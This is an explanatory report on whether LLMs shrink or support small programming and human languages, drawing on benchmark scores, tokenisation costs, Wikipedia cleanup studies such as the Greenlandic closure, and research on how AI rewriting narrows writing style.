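The pessimistic prediction is that the feedback loop will keep shrinking small languages, as fewer people publish libraries and tutorials for them or ask questions about them. The same facts also support a more optimistic prediction, close to Armin Ronacher's view, that LLMs remove the months of learning that kept people away from small languages.

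Griffiths writes that AI removes the penalty for choosing powerful but complex languages, so developers can choose by usefulness. In the same post, she warns that convenience creates patterns that are difficult to reverse, and that designers of new languages can't treat AI support as an afterthought. Both can be true. If a language has enough public code for an LLM to write it well, the LLM makes it easier to try. Otherwise, the LLM puts it at a greater disadvantage to its popular rivals. Rust had enough public code for DeepSeek-V3 and Erlang didn't, but agents that can run a compiler have since lowered the amount needed, perhaps far enough to include Erlang.

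The optimistic view has some support in the list of GitHub's fastest-growing languages, which covers those with at least 1,000 monthly contributors:

| Language | What it is for | Contributors in 2025 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luau | Games on the platform Roblox | over 3,600 | over 194% |
| Typst | Typesetting, mainly academic papers | over 3,600 | over 108% |
| Astro | Websites with a lot of content | over 45,600 | over 78% |
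| Blade | Page templates in the PHP framework Laravel | over 91,100 | over 67% |

People use Luau and Blade to build for Roblox and Laravel, so the growth of these languages is weak evidence of what developers choose freely. Typst is a better example because its main rival, LaTeX, has been the standard for scientific papers for decades and is abundant in LLM training data. Typst's contributors more than doubled, although on the pessimistic view it should struggle to attract anyone who uses an assistant. But GitHub chose these languages because they grew, so the list can't show how many small languages shrank.

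GitHub also counted nearly 3,000 active developers in COBOL. It suspects that many of them were using AI to help make tutorials on how to modernise old programs, which would mean that LLMs brought people to COBOL partly to help others move away from it.

Rust should be the clearest case for the optimistic view. It is hard to learn, its compiler gives detailed error messages that an agent can use, and recent agents often choose it. Stack Overflow's survey fits that view, but RedMonk ranked Rust only 20th in January, behind Dart, a language used mostly for mobile apps. RedMonk writes that assistants should in theory make Rust easier to take up, but that if this is happening, "it's not observable yet". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because RedMonk uses accumulated counts, which would hide a recent surge. Stack Overflow says a White House memo on memory safety, which Rust is designed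 to provide, may have helped Rust's rise.

Evidence on the smallest languages is mixed and weak. In RedMonk's ranking, Zig rose four places to 82nd, and Bicep, a language for setting up Microsoft's cloud services, rose from 79th to 66th. Ballerina, a language for connecting online services, fell from 64th to 74th. MoonBit, a language designed to suit LLMs, was not ranked. RedMonk ranks only languages that appear in both the GitHub and Stack Overflow data, so a language whose users take all their questions to an LLM could be missing however much code they write. RedMonk also warns that rankings this low rest on very little data, so a few busy projects could account for any of these moves.

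Few developers seem to have used assistants to work in a wider range of languages yet. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the most common uses of AI in development were generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%). An agent can now write code in an unfamiliar language with little effort from the programmer, but someone still has to judge the result, and most programmers would rather do that in a language they can read. This favours the languages programmers already know, which keeps Python and JavaScript dominant but also gives Erlang programmers a reason to stay with Erlang.

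## How well chatbots serve speakers of smaller languages

A coding agent that writes poor Erlang can compile the program, read the error message and try again. A chatbot writing in Yoruba has no such automatic check, and only someone who reads Yoruba can spot its mistakes, so the model depends much more on the text and human feedback used to train it.

### How much text each language has

The World Bank's August 2026 blog post *How well does AI speak your language?* plots each language's number of speakers against the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of the addresses. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. The post infers that this skew in training data makes LLMs less accurate and useful in these languages, but it doesn't test any chatbot's answers.

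*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English makes up 41% of the pages, German 6% and Fijian about one page in a million. Automatic language detection probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer.

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its share. Tagalog, the most widely used language of the Philippines, has 80 million speakers. Polish has half as many speakers but about 200 times as many pages, and Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has almost four times as many pages as Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues note that the Philippine web is largely in English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests a similar reason for the shortage of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu text: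 people may publish in English, even as their second or third language, to reach more readers. If so, part of the shift to dominant languages that people fear from chatbots happened earlier, when people began writing for the web.

### Scores on the same questions

The strongest current models answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions translated into 42 languages. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, from June 2026, has older models' scores on a similar translated test:

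| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

(Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The two generations took different versions of the test with different settings, so the comparison between them is approximate.)

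The gap is wider for Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model, and reporting scores as a percentage of the English score understates it. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly, it would answer about 78% of the Yoruba ones correctly, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. People who rely on free or cheap services are more likely to get a model like Haiku than one like Fable.

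Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, also found small gaps between languages. They gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 25 questions from PISA, the international school test for 15-year-olds, in 43 official translations. With high reasoning effort, Claude scored 100% in English, 97% in Basque and 94% in Kazakh, and GPT-5.1 scored 97%, 96% and 93%. Claude's lowest score was 88% in Greek, which has far more text online than Basque. With only 25 questions, a model that gets one question wrong every time loses four percentage points, so differences this small are weak evidence about particular languages. The 43 languages include no sub-Saharan African ones.

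Multiple-choice tests may miss weaknesses that matter to users. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that the usual benchmarks do not faithfully measure multilingual ability. To answer a translated exam question, a model has to understand the question and recall a fact, which it may have learned in English. A correct answer is little evidence that the model can write a whole letter in good Yoruba for a shopkeeper in Ibadan.

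Results from other kinds of test are less even. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored about 97.5 in English but averaged 82 across ten African languages, even though it had the relevant evidence. Its lowest score was 71, in Swahili, which has more text online than most African languages, so the amount of text can't be the only cause.

### Translating there and back

Burkert and colleagues tested writing as well as understanding. They had 53 LLMs, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. Three LLMs from different companies then compared the returned English with the original and rated how much of the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. This avoids needing a judge that knows Fijian better than the model being tested. The scores below come from the 50 hardest sentences, rescaled to run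 from 0 to 1 and averaged over all the models:

| Language | Speakers | Share of Common Crawl | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 215 million | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 135 million | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 310 million | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.5 million | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 6 million | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua (Cusco) | under 1 million | 0.001% | 0.30 |
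| Fijian | 0.35 million | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Fijian's score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the original scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. German's score is about 4.5 on that scale.

The method misses some errors. A model can make a mistake when translating from English and undo it when translating back, and comparing the English texts can't reveal errors in distinctions that English doesn't make. Quechua, for example, has one word for "we" that includes the listener and another that excludes them, so a model that always picked the wrong one could still return perfect English.

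Burkert and colleagues also chose only languages with a settled written standard. They left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two scripts. Most of the world's smaller languages have less institutional support than Quechua or Maltese, so chatbots may serve them worse than these scores suggest.

In a separate task, the models judged whether a sentence contained a grammatical error. They did well on ordinary errors, but on sentences that linguists had written to trick them, the median model did no better than guessing. On these sentences, the models missed errors more often than they objected to correct sentences. For instance, three of five models accepted a Fijian sentence that used the wrong form of the verb "to eat". The trick sentences differ between languages, so the results can't be used to rank languages. They do suggest that a chatbot asked to check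 a text may wrongly tell the writer that it is correct.

How well a chatbot translates a language is probably a fair guide to its other abilities in that language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those that translated a language well generally did well on other tasks in it. It also found that fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that were not machine-translated, so how well chatbots work in nearly all languages is still largely unknown.

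### Too little text to learn from

An ordinary English verb appears in thousands of settings in a model's training data, so the model learns which words follow it, which sound rude and which belong in a contract. A Fijian verb may appear only a few times, often in the same kind of text, and the model has to infer the rest from patterns in other languages. Later tuning widens the gap. Burkert and colleagues write that their ten best-supported languages get dedicated tuning and testing from every major developer, and the other twenty do not.

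The translation score correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in text goes with about the same gain in quality. German has roughly 60,000 times as many pages as Fijian and scores 0.59 higher, or about 0.12 for each tenfold increase. A thousand new pages should therefore help Fijian far more than German, provided they are good pages and not poor machine translations, which also add to the page count.

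Maltese does much better than its web share predicts. Burkert and colleagues suggest that being an official EU language helped, because that status brings investment and carefully translated parallel texts. Maltese has half a million speakers, but these translations appear to have helped it do better than Guarani, which has 6 million.

### More tokens for the same sentence

Developers fix the list of tokens before they train the model. They usually start from single bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly join the pair that occurs most often in a sample until the list reaches a set length, typically 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. A common English word becomes a single token, while a Yoruba word that is rare in the sample stays split into several. Khmer words need more joins because each Khmer letter takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

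*The African Language Tax* (2026) compares the number of tokens needed for the same text in English and in African languages. With o200k, the tokeniser that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, Yoruba needs 1.85 times as many tokens as English. Suppose the shopkeeper's letter takes 400 tokens in English:

1. The Yoruba version takes 400 × 1.85, or about 740 tokens.
2. At $2 per million input tokens, reading the English letter costs 0.08 cents and reading the Yoruba one about 0.15 cents.
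3. A model that can hold 128,000 tokens at once has room for 320 such letters in English and about 173 in Yoruba.

The extra cost of one letter is negligible, but it grows when software resends the whole conversation at every turn. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated this for French, using the prices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. The French conversation reached that threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

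Serval also measured the ratios for several current tokenisers:

| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Google (Gemma 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

(Tokens needed for the same news text, relative to English.)

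The ratios depend somewhat on the translation. *Inherited Weights* (2026) got 1.15 and 1.22 from two Brazilian Portuguese versions of one document. That difference is tiny beside the one between 2.43 and 14.32 for Khmer, which comes from the developers' choices. In a controlled experiment, Serval built small tokenisers from English and French text. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. With a quarter of the sample in French, it needed 1.17 times as many, and adding more French mostly made the tokenisation of English worse. A modest share of a language in the sample can therefore remove most of the gap, although a tokeniser for a hundred languages has to divide its list of tokens among all of them.

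Some developers have already improved their tokenisers. *The African Language Tax* compared tokenisers on the same texts and found that Yoruba needed 2.55 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's GPT-4 tokeniser, but 1.85 times as many with the newer o200k. The ratio for Igbo fell from 2.11 to 1.42. The ratio for Amharic fell only from 9.7 to 7.4, but it was just 2.5 with Google's Gemma 4. For Hindi, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found a ratio of 4.78 with the GPT-4 tokeniser, about three times what Serval measured with o200k on other texts.

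Companies and schools that build services on an LLM pay by the token, unlike people who chat on a free plan, and the models they can run most cheaply do not always suit their language. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 Python debugging exercises into Bengali and four other languages. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, but 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, models that a school could run offline on its own computers. A Bangladeshi company with a small budget might reasonably offer its coding tutor in English, even if its pupils would prefer Bengali.

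In Sapenov and Savelka's test, the models also tended to be less accurate in languages that cost more to process, with a correlation between cost and accuracy of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT-5.1. A shortage of text in a language could explain both the higher cost and the lower accuracy, so this does not show that extra tokens cause mistakes.

### Processing close to English

An LLM passes text through a series of layers, the last of which produces the next token. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues examined what Meta's Llama 2 models would produce if they stopped at an earlier layer. Their prompts had one correct next word, such as a request to translate a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word for the right concept was more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the models' internal concepts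 lie closer to English than to other languages, a weaker claim than that the models translate everything into English. Llama 2 may be an extreme case, because about 90% of its training text was English.

The intermediate language is not always English. When Sapenov and Savelka questioned Claude in Kazakh, it wrote parts of its reasoning in Russian and sometimes switched languages within one response. This written reasoning may differ from what happens in the model's layers. The researchers noticed the Russian only because one of them knows both languages, and they suspect that similar switches occur elsewhere.

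A model's reliance on a dominant language can help it serve speakers of a smaller one. If a model stores a medical fact in a form that several languages share, it can learn the fact from English textbooks and use it in a Yoruba answer. This may be why Fable 5.2 scores so well in Yoruba despite the shortage of Yoruba text. But the dominant language's distinctions and assumptions can carry over too. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist from Sri Lanka, describes an AI-written maths problem in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with Ceylon tea as a gift. The arithmetic may be right, but the gift is an odd choice because Ceylon is the old name for Sri Lanka, where the tea grows. A shortage of Sri Lankan text could explain this mistake as well as carried-over assumptions could.

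### Switching to English or not using AI

People who find a chatbot's Yoruba poor may switch to English or stop using the chatbot. Switching strengthens the feedback loop, whereas those who stop go on writing much as before.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) found some evidence that language barriers reduce AI use. Their paper, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and territories. In countries where the main language has little digital text, 9.9% used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. These countries also tend to be poorer. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that 12.1% of people in these countries would use AI if language were no obstacle, instead of 10.0%. That is about a fifth more users, but the increase accounts for less than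 a fifth of the raw gap.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4% to 38% for the increase in users, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include no effect. The classification of countries is also debatable. Nigeria, Kenya and Fiji count as high-resource, presumably because English is an official language there, so the study wrongly groups Yoruba speakers with speakers of high-resource languages. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the study lists Indonesian among languages with a moderate amount of text. Misra and colleagues report that other classifications gave similar or larger effects. The usage figures come from Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2026) says it adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access, which is hardest to do well where few people own a computer.

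Other barriers, such as the price of mobile data, probably matter more than how well a chatbot handles someone's language. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of a World Bank atlas, that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget, and under 5% of people used basic digital services in 2023.

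Comparing countries also can't show which language people type in. Ranathunga predicts that as more of life becomes digital, people will move towards the languages that AI supports better. The main example given is education, since most tutoring software is made for English. This fits Bromham and colleagues' finding that more schooling went with greater language endangerment, but it is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to follow bilingual people, such as Nigerians who speak Yoruba and English, and see whether those with access to a chatbot write less Yoruba over the years. A short experiment could at least give them the same tasks with a model that writes good Yoruba and one that writes poor Yoruba, and count how often they switch to English.

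### ChatGPT in other languages

The best evidence against a general drift to English is the range of languages people use with chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users on individual plans mainly use a language other than English. The most common of these are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

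If ChatGPT were pushing most people into English, the share of other languages should have fallen as ChatGPT spread. Use of Kazakh has grown even though many people in Kazakhstan also speak Russian, which LLMs handle far better. Kazakh speakers evidently find ChatGPT's Kazakh good enough to use, even if some models still switch to Russian when reasoning.

The figures are less informative about small languages. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic each have hundreds of millions of speakers. The list of fastest-growing languages includes only those with at least a million users in June 2026, so it leaves out languages whose speakers tried ChatGPT and gave up. A large percentage increase from a very small share can also add few people. English may still be the main language of close to half the users, although fewer than one in five people in the world speak it.

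OpenAI also assigns each person a single language, the one they use in the most messages. A student in Lagos who writes 60% of her messages in English and 40% in Yoruba counts as an English user. The figures would record one change if she used to write mostly in Yoruba, but they would miss a later drop in her Yoruba messages from 40% to 5%. OpenAI could answer much of the question about bilingual users by publishing how people's mix of languages changes over time.

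### How many languages chatbots can reach

The quality gap is shrinking for languages that developers work on. In Burkert and colleagues' test, the average translation score for the ten languages with the weakest support rose from 0.33 among the earliest models to 0.51 among the latest, while the score for the ten best-supported languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models scored about 0.74 on the ten weakest-supported languages. The trend is based on models from different companies, few of them released before 2025, so the early averages are less certain than the recent ones.

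Few of the world's languages benefit from this work so far. According to CircleID's industry commentary *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*, ChatGPT officially supports 59 of about 7,100 living languages, or 0.8%. The share of speakers covered is much higher, because most people speak one of the larger languages. A chatbot may also work in languages that its maker doesn't list, but with no promise of quality.

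Some projects aim to cover many more languages. Meta's No Language Left Behind, released in 2022, translates between 200 languages, nearly 3% of the world's total. Apertus, an open LLM that Swiss universities released in 2025, was trained on text in over 1,800 languages, or about a quarter. But the number of languages in a model's training data overstates how many it handles well. Fijian is presumably in the training data of most large models, yet they still lose much of the meaning when they translate text into Fijian and back.

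Even Apertus's training data leaves out about 5,300 languages. Many have few speakers and little or no writing, so there may never be enough text to train a chatbot in the usual way. Most of their speakers also know a larger language, such as Spanish or Indonesian, and will use a chatbot in that. For a family that speaks Quechua and Spanish, a useful Spanish chatbot adds one more activity in Spanish, alongside television and school.

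## Machine-translated Wikipedias and the revival of small languages

If someone publishes a chatbot's clumsy Fijian, the text can enter the next model's training data, which is the last step of the feedback loop. Wikipedia is a likely place for this to happen because it has editions in more than 340 languages, developers routinely train models on it, and for some small languages it is one of the main sources of text online.

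### The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but hardly any wrote for its Wikipedia. The Language Committee of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, agreed to close the edition on 12 September 2025. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and that most articles were short or unintelligible.

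MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had used machine translation to write articles for the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland* summarises the findings. The translation tools produced grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd facts. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it. The edition's single active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete such pages.

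The committee cited the risk of harm to Greenlandic, the lack of real users and a seemingly negative attitude in Greenland to the project. It moved any remaining content to the Wikimedia Incubator, where new editions start. This stops the edition from growing but does not remove copies that developers have already downloaded.

LLMs are only partly responsible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs produced the first nonsense, and tools such as Google Translate added more later. An edition with a dozen regular writers could probably have kept up with deleting it.

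Larger editions have since restricted LLMs. In February 2026, the German edition voted 208 to 108 to ban text that LLMs create or edit, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. The English edition followed in March by 40 votes to 2, according to QOSHE's *Wikipedia is shutting the door on AI-written articles* (2026). Both made exceptions for translation, which caused the trouble in Greenlandic. Each rule covers only its own edition, and small editions have few people to pass or enforce such rules.

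### Machine-made text in other editions

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues cleaned every edition except English with filters that developers normally use on web pages. These removed text in the wrong script and identical or nearly identical articles. Together, the filters cut 29% of the articles and 12% of the text.

Some of the worst results came from large editions. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, and the near-duplicate filter removed 80% of them. Automated accounts had written an estimated 99% of the edition. Most of these articles follow templates, so they are repetitive, but their Cebuano is not necessarily bad.

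The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles because they were exact copies of others, and many contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". Earlier researchers had found that its writers did not seem to be native speakers and left out the accents that Yoruba needs. But a small edition can be good. Among the languages with the least digital text, 113 have editions in the cleanest of the four groups that Tatariya and colleagues defined. Some of these editions probably have dedicated moderators.

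*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) counted translated articles more directly, by checking 889 articles for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's own translation tool had created them. It flagged 13% overall. The share was 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15% in Hindi, and 7% or less in most European editions. A flag doesn't mean an article is faulty, since a careful editor may have corrected the translation.

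That study's main purpose was to measure how differently the editions describe the same topics. Translated articles could homogenise the editions, but leaving out the flagged articles barely changed the results.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, 2026) estimates that LLMs have affected about 1% of Wikipedia's text in certain categories. The Swahili count measures something different because it includes the output of older bots and translation tools.

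### Why errors matter more in a small language

A person with a translation program can add as much text to Greenlandic as to English, but the supply of good text depends on how many people write the language. Suppose, for illustration, that a small language has 1 million words of good text online and a large one has 10 billion. Each year, speakers add 5% of the starting amount, and a few enthusiasts add 500,000 faulty words to each language.

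| Time passed | Good text, small language | Faulty text, either language | Faulty share, small language | Faulty share, large language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 million words | 0.5 million words | 32% | 0.005% |
| 3 years | 1.15 million words | 1.5 million words | 57% | 0.013% |
| 10 years | 1.5 million words | 5 million words | 77% | 0.033% |

In reality, English attracts far more machine-written text than Greenlandic does, so its faulty share would be higher than in this example. The example also assumes that the translation program never gets worse, but its errors could increase if developers trained the next version on the mixed text.

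Filtering out 80% of the faulty text after three years would cut its share of the small language's text from 57% to 21%. But Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that automatic filters may discard genuine but unusual writing and keep machine-written text. Filters also have to recognise the language first. A widely used program for sorting Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia articles, so faulty articles could affect which web pages are classified as Greenlandic.

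Wikipedia's importance as a source of training text varies by language. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) gathered 915 million words of good Yiddish, of which the Yiddish Wikipedia supplied only 2.8 million, or 0.3%. Most of the rest came from digitised books. If the Yiddish Wikipedia filled up with errors, developers could leave it out and lose little text, but a language without a large printed literature has no comparable source to fall back on.

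### Whether bad text has damaged later models

The Greenlandic case shows that bad text reached the web, but not that it made any later model worse. Showing that would require training the same model with and without the suspect text.

Tatariya and colleagues similarly trained small models in 50 languages on either the raw or the filtered Wikipedia, then tested how well each model identified the topic of a text. Most scores differed by less than five percentage points, so the removed text usually made little difference. Filtering improved the Cebuano model by 12% but worsened the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by a similar amount, probably because too little text was left. When the researchers instead adapted a larger multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering helped.

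These tests could easily miss the Greenlandic problem. The filters check for copies and foreign scripts but not for fluent-looking nonsense, which Tatariya and colleagues say is hard to detect without human readers. A model can also recognise that a text is about football even if the grammar is wrong.

The Yiddish study comes closer to showing damage. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. In mC4, a large collection of web text for training models, only 42% of the pages labelled Yiddish came from known Yiddish sources. At least 30% were machine translations and 22% were in Hebrew. Hebrew-derived words made up 3.6% of the words in the translated pages, compared with 10.2% in the native ones.

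Katz and colleagues then had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish. Hebrew-derived words made up 1.6% of the content words in Llama's translations, compared with 6.2% in the original Yiddish. Llama often used the Germanic word for "family" or "face" where the Yiddish writers had used the Hebrew-derived one. A standard score for translation quality barely reflected this loss, so a developer relying on that score could miss it.

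This pattern would be expected if Llama had learned from machine-translated Yiddish, but it has other possible explanations. Llama was trained on far more German than Yiddish, which could push its vocabulary towards German even if all its Yiddish pages were good. Llama's Yiddish had a smaller share of Hebrew-derived words than the translated web pages did, although the texts covered different subjects. Katz and colleagues say only that mC4 is similar to Llama's probable training data. The mC4 dataset dates from 2021, so its translations came from programs older than ChatGPT.

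Whatever the cause, the researchers undid much of the damage by training Llama further on their good Yiddish text, mixed with some English. The model's share of Hebrew-derived words rose from 1.6% to 4.7% after about 207 hours of training on one graphics processor.

Researchers call the broader worry "model collapse", in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. Jarvis and colleagues argue that this threatens small languages most, because generated text can more easily overwhelm them. In their theoretical model, reducing a language model's error tenfold normally takes ten times as much data, but it takes a hundred times as much if a tenth of the data is machine-made. English might have that much more text, but Fijian does not. The calculation depends on an assumption about how poor the machine-made text is, and they acknowledge that it may be pessimistic.

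Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, consider the general fear of model collapse exaggerated. They examined 28 studies and found eight definitions of collapse. Many of the alarming results assume that developers throw away all earlier data and train each model only on its predecessor's output, which developers don't do in practice. But Schaeffer and colleagues do take seriously the loss of rare material. Yiddish's Hebrew-derived words could be lost in this way. Their reassurance also assumes that developers keep enlarging and improving their data, which is much harder for Greenlandic than for English.

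### Communities that build their own tools

Unlike the Greenlandic Wikipedia, the Nawat one has been revived, although Nawat, spoken mainly in El Salvador, has far fewer speakers. The edition spent 16 years in the Wikimedia Incubator, dormant for much of that time, until a group organised and trained volunteers. Wikimedia recognised it in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). A small language apparently needs only a few committed writers to keep an edition going, and having tens of thousands of speakers doesn't protect it if they don't edit.

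AI can be part of such work when people who know the language check the results. Greenland's language authority, Oqaasileriffik, offers its own translation program, a spellchecker, a speech synthesiser, and a searchable collection of Greenlandic texts. The main difference between these tools and the ones that filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia is that an official body with Greenlandic experts is responsible for them and can correct its own translator.

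Other projects have made different arrangements about who controls the data:

- **Inuktut (Canada):** The Government of Nunavut worked with Microsoft to add the Inuktut languages to Microsoft's translator. Microsoft describes the store of translated sentences behind the project as owned by the community.
- **Te reo Māori (New Zealand):** The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech recognition from recordings that its community contributed, and it controls the use of those recordings.
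- **Icelandic:** The government worked with OpenAI in 2023, and volunteers helped to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. This gave speakers a better chatbot, but the model belongs to OpenAI.
- **Yiddish:** The Yiddish Book Center, an American cultural organisation, licensed its digital library for training. The researchers also used public posts from two Yiddish forums under fair-use rules, after removing usernames.

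Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that Inuit developers want Inuktitut AI technology to stay in community hands to guard against malicious use. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, a review of projects in Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, treats this as a question of data sovereignty, meaning a people's right to decide how others use its recordings and texts.

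There is little evidence that any of these tools has increased the number of speakers. A rise in census figures would not show that the tools caused it. New Zealand, for example, has had Māori-immersion preschools since the 1980s, and these could account for an increase that began before speech recognition worked well. A better test would be to give a transcription or tutoring tool to some language classes and not others, then compare how much the learners speak a year later.

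UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, estimates that only about 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have an adequate presence online. Its roadmap calls for developers to extend translation and speech recognition to small and endangered languages, according to the news agency Anadolu's article *Yapay zeka çağında küçük diller dijital dünyanın dışında kalıyor*. The article also quotes two linguists who think people must do other work first. One of them, Julia Sallabank, points out that many small languages have no standard spelling, full dictionary or digital text collection.

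Nicholas Evans reports that five years of fieldwork in Papua New Guinea produced about 35,000 words of analysed text, roughly 1/26,000 of the Yiddish collection. He thinks speech recognition could greatly speed up transcription, one of the most time-consuming parts of fieldwork, as long as speakers and linguists check the result. He also thinks AI could contribute a lot to digital lessons for young people who didn't learn the language at home.

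### Whether LLMs matter beside the older causes

Greenlandic was under pressure from Danish long before anyone machine-translated Wikipedia articles into it, and a flawless Greenlandic Wikipedia would have left that pressure in place. According to Eurac Research, Danish still dominates the administration, although Greenland gained home rule in 1979 and made Greenlandic its official language in 2009. Danes who often don't speak Greenlandic fill many posts that require higher education. Greenlandic is a main language of teaching in the lower years, but Danish takes over in upper secondary school.

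Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about Manegacha, a small language spoken near the city of Rongwo. Its speakers have almost no political influence, and the city has already expanded onto some of their land. The article concludes that AI will do nothing about the "privilege and conceit" behind the loss of languages. A chatbot in Manegacha would not return land or give its speakers a say in local schools.

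This argument convincingly explains why most languages are endangered, and it fits the earlier evidence that roads and schooling are associated with language loss. But it doesn't rule out an additional effect of LLMs, since a weak language can suffer from pressures that a strong one would withstand. Anadolu reports that young people abandon languages missing from technology, but gives no figures for how many do so for that reason.

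AI translation could also either help or harm small languages. Islands Business quotes the novelist and interpreter Diego Marani, who expects it to make learning languages unnecessary for individuals. Needing a larger language is one of the usual reasons people shift to it. If a phone translated Danish letters reliably, a Greenlander would have less need for Danish, but Danish officials in Greenland would also have less reason to learn Greenlandic.

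## How AI writing help changes the way different people write

People also use LLMs to write in a language they already know. A student might ask a chatbot to polish an essay, or someone writing an email might accept a suggested end to a sentence. Because these tools rely on the same few LLMs, they could make people's dialects, regional habits and personal quirks less distinct.

### What polishing does to a text

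*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) tested this on human writing from before ChatGPT. Three LLMs (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B) each rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, following plain instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

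The researchers scored each text for complexity by averaging five measures. Four concern vocabulary: how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, how unpredictable the words are, what share of them are distinct, and how many occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. The variance of these scores measures how much the texts differ in complexity, so it would be low whether everyone wrote simply or everyone wrote elaborately.

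| LLM | Instruction | Change in variance, abstracts | Change in variance, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Use the best syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
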